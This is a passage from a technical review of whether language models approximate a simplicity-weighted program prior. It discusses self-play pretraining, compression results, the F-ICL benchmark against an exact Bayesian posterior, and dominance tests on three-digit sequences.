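For web text, the exponent α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in earlier work that trained directly on text. The exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches the floor E, so a larger one doesn't mean that self-play predicts text better. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor without natural data, because self-play can't teach facts about the world. They used losses on text and DNA to choose training settings, so the tests were not entirely independent of natural data. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

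Self-play also sped up later training on natural data. A model initialized with the self-play weights converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million from random weights. On images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. These figures exclude the self-play itself, which had a budget of 34 billion tokens, roughly 200 times the number saved on either dataset. Cowsik and colleagues argue that one self-play model can serve as the starting point for many later runs.

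Pretraining on real data can also give a head start that shrinks with further training. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) cites evidence that such pretraining helps most when data for the final task are scarce. It searches for data-generating programs by measuring how well a network trained on their output does on the final task, so the choice of programs depends directly on that task. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) also tailors its training data to a particular domain, in this case text. It trains a transformer on a synthetic source that contains no language but shares some of the statistics of text, then tests whether the transformer can learn real text from its context alone.

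## Language models scored against an enumerated program prior

Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled programs at random, so they could only put an upper bound on the loss of the mixture that their networks were meant to learn. If the programs are short enough, a computer can run them all and calculate the mixture exactly. In 2026, researchers did this and compared the result with the probabilities from ordinary language models not trained for the task.

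Two results from 2023 gave some reason to expect language models to resemble a program prior. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions. Delétang and colleagues used language models as general-purpose compressors, which encode data in about as many bits as the model's log-loss on it. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than most files anyone would compress with it.

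By contrast, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) report in *The Density of Thought* that language models prefer sentences with deeply nested grammar. They scored 3,204 Wikipedia sentences with ten models released between 2019 and 2023, and found that the score gap between deep and shallow sentences grew by 21% from GPT-2 XL to Mistral 7B. However, the direction of this gap is unclear, because they define the score as a negative log-likelihood, which would make the deep sentences less probable, but interpret it as a log-probability.

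Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained four small models on artificial sentences with seven levels of nesting. When every level was equally common, the models gave slightly too much probability to the deeper ones. The models were also more accurate when the corpus favoured deep sentences (average KL divergence 0.041) than when it favoured shallow ones (0.097). But the reported biases have opposite signs in these two cases, which suggests that the models mostly made both distributions too even. Nesting depth also differs from program length, since a short recursive program can produce a deeply nested sentence.

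### Compression without a program prior

A predictor that gives shorter programs more weight compresses well because it dominates every program in its mixture. But good compression doesn't imply that a predictor works this way. For example, a predictor that only counts how often each letter follows another also compresses English, without weighting any programs.

The two kinds of predictor perform very differently on a string such as 1 10 11 100 101, the binary numbers written in order without the spaces. A very short program prints this string, so a program-weighted mixture would soon predict it almost perfectly. The counting predictor would gain little, because 0 and 1 eventually follow every short pattern about equally often. Photographs and speech contain much statistical regularity, so success on them doesn't show which kind of predictor a model is. Zenil and colleagues therefore recommend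 tests that hold statistical regularity fixed and vary the length of the program behind the data.

Another approach is to ask the model for the program itself. In the KoLMogorov Test, which Ori Yoran and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model is given a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did poorly, although newer models have replaced both. A poor result doesn't show that a model predicts badly, because it could give the right continuation a high probability without being able to write the program.

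### An exact posterior over short programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compared models' probabilities directly with a program-weighted posterior. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a machine called F that works on a tape of bits and has five instructions:

- `<` and `>` move one cell left or right.
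- `+` flips the current bit.
- `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1.

The tape starts with the input, surrounded by zeros. The output is whatever the program leaves on the stretch of tape it visited. For example, the program `>+` moves to the second bit and flips it, so it turns 10 into 11. The program `[>]+` moves right until it finds a 0 and flips it, so it also turns 10 into 11.

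A program of L instructions takes (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, because each position holds one of the five instructions or an end marker. `>+` therefore takes 8 bits and `[>]+` takes 13. Suppose a model has seen only that 10 becomes 11, and must now predict the output for 11. The shorter program gives 10 and the longer one gives 111. If these were the only two programs, the posterior odds would favour 10 by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A second example in which 110 becomes 111 would rule out the shorter program.

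Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a fixed set of inputs, for at most 1,024 steps each. They defined the probability of an output as its share of the total weight of the programs that fit the examples. For the comparison with language models, they also penalised running time in these weights, much like the speed prior does. Because an empty tape is all zeros, the machine is biased towards outputs with many zeros. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias exactly by giving each program an extra bit that determines whether it runs with zeros and ones swapped.

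The evaluation used two kinds of task. In 120 induction tasks, a model saw up to eight examples of a hidden program's behaviour and had to give the program's output for a new input. In 300 continuation tasks, it saw a program's output one bit at a time and had to predict whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end. The hidden programs in the induction tasks had at most six instructions, and the main comparison used a posterior over programs up to that length. Extending the posterior to programs of up to 13 instructions changed it very little, and the ranking of the models on the induction tasks stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.975.

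Ozelim and Zenil compared models with this posterior using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 1 bit. They converted it to a score that is 1 for the exact posterior and 0 for the worst possible predictor. A predictor that chooses at random among 0, 1 and the end scores exactly ½.

### Correct answers from different probabilities

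The panel had 105 runs, many of them the same model at different numerical precisions. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-5.6. Probabilities were available for 81 runs of 46 models. Of those models, 45 scored below ½, meaning they were farther from the posterior than random keystrokes were. The exception, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51.

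Yet some of these models usually answered correctly. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 92% of the induction tasks right after eight examples but scored only 0.43 for its probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time and scored 0.33. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, so two predictors can agree on every answer and still give very different probabilities. After eight examples, the exact posterior gave the true output a probability of 0.999, while the models gave it 0.58.

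The models' average accuracy was lower, at 62% after eight examples, and their errors didn't look like those of a predictor that favours simple programs too strongly. Among the 42 commercially hosted runs with complete answers, only 2.8% of errors matched the answer with the highest posterior probability, while 41% exactly copied an output shown in the prompt. The share of copied outputs rose to 70% of errors after eight examples. Nearly half of the errors had the wrong number of bits.

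The 2.8% figure is less informative than it seems, because an error can match the posterior's most probable answer only when that answer is wrong. The most probable answer was right in 98% of tasks after four examples and in all of them after five. A more useful figure would be how often models gave the most probable answer when it was wrong. The high rate of copying is better evidence, because copying was possible at every stage after the first example.

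Larger models gave more correct answers but didn't get measurably closer to the posterior. Across 32 models of known size, the rank correlation with the number of parameters was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.10 for the probability score. With so few models, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.43, so a moderate effect of scale remains possible. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the probability score in both families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare matched versions. In one, Ministral-3-14B, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.39.

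The comparisons also don't test the newest systems the way people usually run them, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. OpenAI provides probabilities for its recent models only when reasoning is switched off, and Anthropic and xAI don't provide them at all. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore don't show what it would predict after working through the examples.

### What the models were not told

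The prompts described the data as the output of a fixed program but didn't specify the machine, the prior or the limits on program length. A model that updated perfectly from a different prior would therefore have scored below 1, and the size of the gap doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of faulty updating. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this, describing the score as a joint measure of a model's updating and the prior it applies to the words "a fixed program". They say that a gap is not a sign of irrationality.

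The choice of machine matters a great deal for programs this short. A 13-instruction program takes 37 bits, and translating between F and another machine could easily take as many. Python can reverse a string with one short expression, while F has to build everything from moves, flips and loops. A model that has read a lot of Python might reasonably treat reversal as simple, and it would score worse on the benchmark for doing so. Ozelim and Zenil state that the invariance theorem does not rule out this effect at this scale.

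They offer two partial replies. The first is that, for strings of up to 12 bits, complexity on their symmetrised version of F has a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with published values from a different family of small Turing machines. The two approaches therefore rank individual strings alike, but nobody has calculated the posterior for these tasks on a second machine. The second reply is dominance, which limits the total loss of any Bayesian mixture of deterministic programs to log₂(1/w) bits if the true program has weight w. In 86.7% of the continuations, the models had already lost more than 10 bits.

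But 10 bits is a small allowance. It corresponds to a weight of about one in 1,000, and even a three-instruction program weighs less than that on F. The exact posterior lost an average of 2.65 bits per symbol on these tasks, or about 17 bits per output. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that outputs of at most eight bits can't rule out a rival prior with a larger allowance.

### Selected tasks and the end of the output

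The exact posterior has a high loss, 2.65 bits per symbol, because the continuation tasks weren't drawn from the prior. Programs drawn from the prior would mostly have had very short, simple outputs. Ozelim and Zenil instead chose equal numbers of tasks at each output length from three to eight bits, and at each of three levels of complexity. This makes the test more varied, but the posterior is no longer the best predictor of the selected tasks. Random keystrokes had a loss of only 1.59 bits per symbol, and 39 of the 80 runs with usable continuation results also predicted the data better than the posterior did. A score below ½ therefore doesn't mean that a model predicts worse than chance.

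The distortion is greatest for predictions of where the output ends. No selected output was shorter than three bits, but the posterior gave an average probability of 0.37 to an output ending after one bit and 0.82 to one ending after two. A model therefore lost points for correctly expecting the output to continue. Predictions about the end account for 89% of the measured divergence in the continuation tasks.

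The models made real mistakes here too. At the first position, where the output couldn't end, the median model gave ending a probability of 0.44. The prompt marked the end with a full stop, which may have contributed. Replacing the full stop with the letter x changed the divergence by as much as 0.24 bits in a test of five models.

Ozelim and Zenil checked the main result by ignoring the end of the output and comparing only the relative probabilities of 0 and 1. 69 of 80 runs were still farther from the posterior than random keystrokes, with an average divergence of 0.121 bits against 0.057 for the keystrokes. This is good evidence that the models' probabilities differ from the F posterior. But the ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the original one, so the findings about scale and instruction tuning depend heavily on how models predict the end of an output and are much weaker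 evidence of which bits they expect.

The random-keystroke predictor also has a bias towards short outputs. It gives an output of n bits a probability of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, which falls exponentially with length, as it would for a machine that could only print bits and stop. A fixed table of expected symbol frequencies under the posterior scored 0.60 while ignoring the examples, but building that table required access to the posterior. Predictors that only counted symbols or pairs of symbols in the data scored 0.41 and 0.45, in the same range as the language models. Ozelim and Zenil conclude that the models' probabilities resemble simple sequence statistics, or a machine without loops, more than they resemble F. This conclusion seems better supported than any interpretation of the absolute scores.

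### Dominance on sequences of three digits

Another test is whether a model dominates a simple predictor, meaning that the model's total loss never exceeds the predictor's by more than a fixed number of bits. This test doesn't require comparing the model with one particular posterior. Zenil and colleagues report such measurements for 26 open models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters.

They defined a class of 177,591 generators that produce sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a short block, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. A generator's description length depends on how many digits it takes to specify. Repeating a single digit takes 3.58 bits, while a rule that uses the previous two digits takes 20.43 bits, because it needs a nine-entry table and two starting digits. The simplest generators have about 117,000 times the prior weight of the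 most complex.

The simple baseline was the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, with a small correction for digits not yet seen. If a mixture M gives KT a weight of 0.10 and divides the other 0.90 among the generators, then M(x) is at least 0.10 × KT(x) for any sequence x, because the generators can only add to M's probability. M's total loss on a sequence of any length is therefore at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than KT's.

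All 26 language models exceeded this limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model lost 4.5 bits more than KT, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. KT uses at least 5.6 bits for any sequence of this length, so the median model used more than 42 bits on its worst sequence. A predictor that gave each digit a probability of one third would have used only 38 bits, so the median model must have given a very low probability to some digits that occurred.

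Still, missing the 3.32-bit limit is weak evidence against a resemblance to the universal prior, because the limit comes from the chosen KT weight of 0.10. With a weight of 0.044, the limit would be 4.5 bits, and the best model would meet it. A universal prior would probably give KT far less weight than that. On a machine where KT takes a hypothetical 100 bits to write, the universal prior could trail KT by about 100 bits and still dominate it.

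The test can penalise a network for learning the program prior well. Without KT, an exact mixture over the generators would give zero probability to a random sequence that none of them produces, so its loss would be infinite. Zenil and colleagues trained a network on samples from the generators, and it trailed KT by 112.4 bits. That result shows the value of including KT in the mixture, but it doesn't show that the network had failed to learn which generators are simple.

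A better test of dominance is whether the gap stops growing. Zenil and colleagues extended the sequences to 256 digits for six models. For the three closest to the limit, the gap stayed roughly constant from 96 digits onwards, at between 7 and 13 bits. For the other three, it kept growing by about 20% to 50% each time the sequence length doubled. So only the first three behaved as a mixture containing KT would, at least up to 256 digits.

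The measurement has a weakness that affects the better models most. Language models also give probability to letters, spaces and other tokens. The researchers discarded that probability, up to 83% of the total for one model, and rescaled the probabilities of the three digits. The three models whose gaps levelled off also gave the most probability to other tokens, so the apparent dominance may partly come from the rescaling.

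Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 generators, whatever the weights. They rejected that possibility in 80 of 91 tests. But a model fails this test if it gives any noticeable probability to a continuation that no generator produces. The universal prior would fail too, since it includes programs other than those generators.

As in F-ICL, scale had no clear effect. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family distributed their losses more like the program-weighted mixture, but the trend was reversed in the Gemma 4 family. Much of the Qwen trend disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit. An inductive bias should not depend so much on formatting, so these measurements may reflect how the models process digits more than how they weigh programs.

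### A uniform mixture against a program-weighted one

Zenil and his collaborators develop methods that estimate complexity by running many small programs, and they argue that AI systems need this kind of explicit search. They therefore have an interest in showing that language models lack it. That interest makes their own comparison of search methods worth examining, but it isn't a reason to reject the measurements.

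In that experiment, Zenil and colleagues built a library of 11,250 rules for generating bits and picked 48 as targets, 12 from each of four families. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a target's output and predicted the next 64. The search methods kept the library rules that matched the 16 bits and combined their predictions, using different weights:

| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Targets recovered exactly |
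|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every matching rule | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| Weights from a separate complexity estimate | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| Weights that halve with each extra bit of program | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Small transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 53.8% | 2.1% |

Searching the library helped, but the program-weighted mixture did worse than the equally weighted one. Part of the reason may be that the researchers took the same number of targets from each family instead of drawing them from the program prior. If the targets are more complex than programs typically drawn from that prior, favouring short programs hurts performance. Equal weighting is also biased, because restricting the library to 11,250 rules already excludes most possible continuations. In this experiment, the choice of library mattered more than the weights within it.

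The transformer is a weak stand-in for language models. It started from random weights and trained on only 16 bits, so it had no chance to learn the kinds of rules in the library. A fairer comparison would use a transformer trained on outputs from many other rules in the library, as Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on many programs.

The last row supports the argument about compression. Context tree weighting had a much lower loss on the next bit than the transformer, 0.81 bits against 6.89, but predicted the following 64 bits no better. Zenil and colleagues infer that a model can predict well locally without access to the rule that generated the data. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that any one complexity measure is best.

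### Weaker forms of approximation

Both sets of measurements count most directly against the claim that current models, given an ordinary prompt, weight programs roughly as a small general-purpose machine would. Neither set rules out every sense in which a language model might approximate Solomonoff induction.

A weaker claim is that a model has a program prior relative to a very different reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues define simplicity relative to everything the observer already has, which for a language model would include whatever it retained from its training text. Copying the last answer may be a very short program on such a machine, while flipping the first 0 may be a long one. But Sterkenburg's objection applies, because almost any predictions will fit if researchers can choose the machine afterwards.

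Changes in a model's answers as it sees more examples provide some evidence that depends less on the machine. Once every program that fits the examples gives the same output for the new input, a Bayesian predictor over deterministic programs can't change its answer, because further examples only remove programs. The exact posterior's answer sometimes went from correct to wrong after one or two examples, when several outputs were still possible, but it always became correct again. The language models lost about one correct answer for every two they gained. Of the tasks a model had solved at some point, 24% ended with a wrong answer after eight examples.

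Ozelim and Zenil trust this finding more than the absolute scores, but they note that a change of answer doesn't by itself contradict every prior. Another prior might keep several outputs possible for longer than F does, and a predictor that allowed for errors in the examples could also change its answer later. But a prior that explained so many reversals would have to be quite unlike one that favours short, exact programs.

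Other results are more favourable to the models. On the induction tasks, the average score was 0.41 over all stages but 0.49 when the model had seen at least seven examples, and the number of runs above ½ rose from one to 25 out of 81. On the continuation tasks, 38 of 45 groups of related models were closer to the posterior late in the output than earlier. With predictions about the end excluded, the models' loss per symbol also fell along the output in a way compatible with a fixed total allowance. The models therefore learned from the evidence, although more slowly and less reliably than the exact posterior.

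That is consistent with the results on Markov chains, where transformers came very close to exact Bayesian predictions but had trained on the same family of sources. A language model has probably seen very little output from machines like F. It may update well on the kinds of patterns common in text and code but still have a poor prior for short bit strings.

Ozelim and Zenil propose an experiment that would help separate these explanations. One group of prompts would stay unchanged, a second would describe the machine, the prior and the limits, and a third would also explain how the researchers selected the tasks. If the description closed most of the gap, the original problem would have been the prior. If it didn't, the model might be unable to carry out the calculation, since finding the programs that fit is hard even with full instructions.

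They also suggest training a network on a universal machine's programs and scoring it in the same way. No predictor without access to the exact posterior has yet scored clearly above ½, so it isn't known how high a practical system can score. If a small network trained on outputs from F scored 0.9, the low scores of language models would reflect what they had learned rather than a limit on what networks of this kind can compute.
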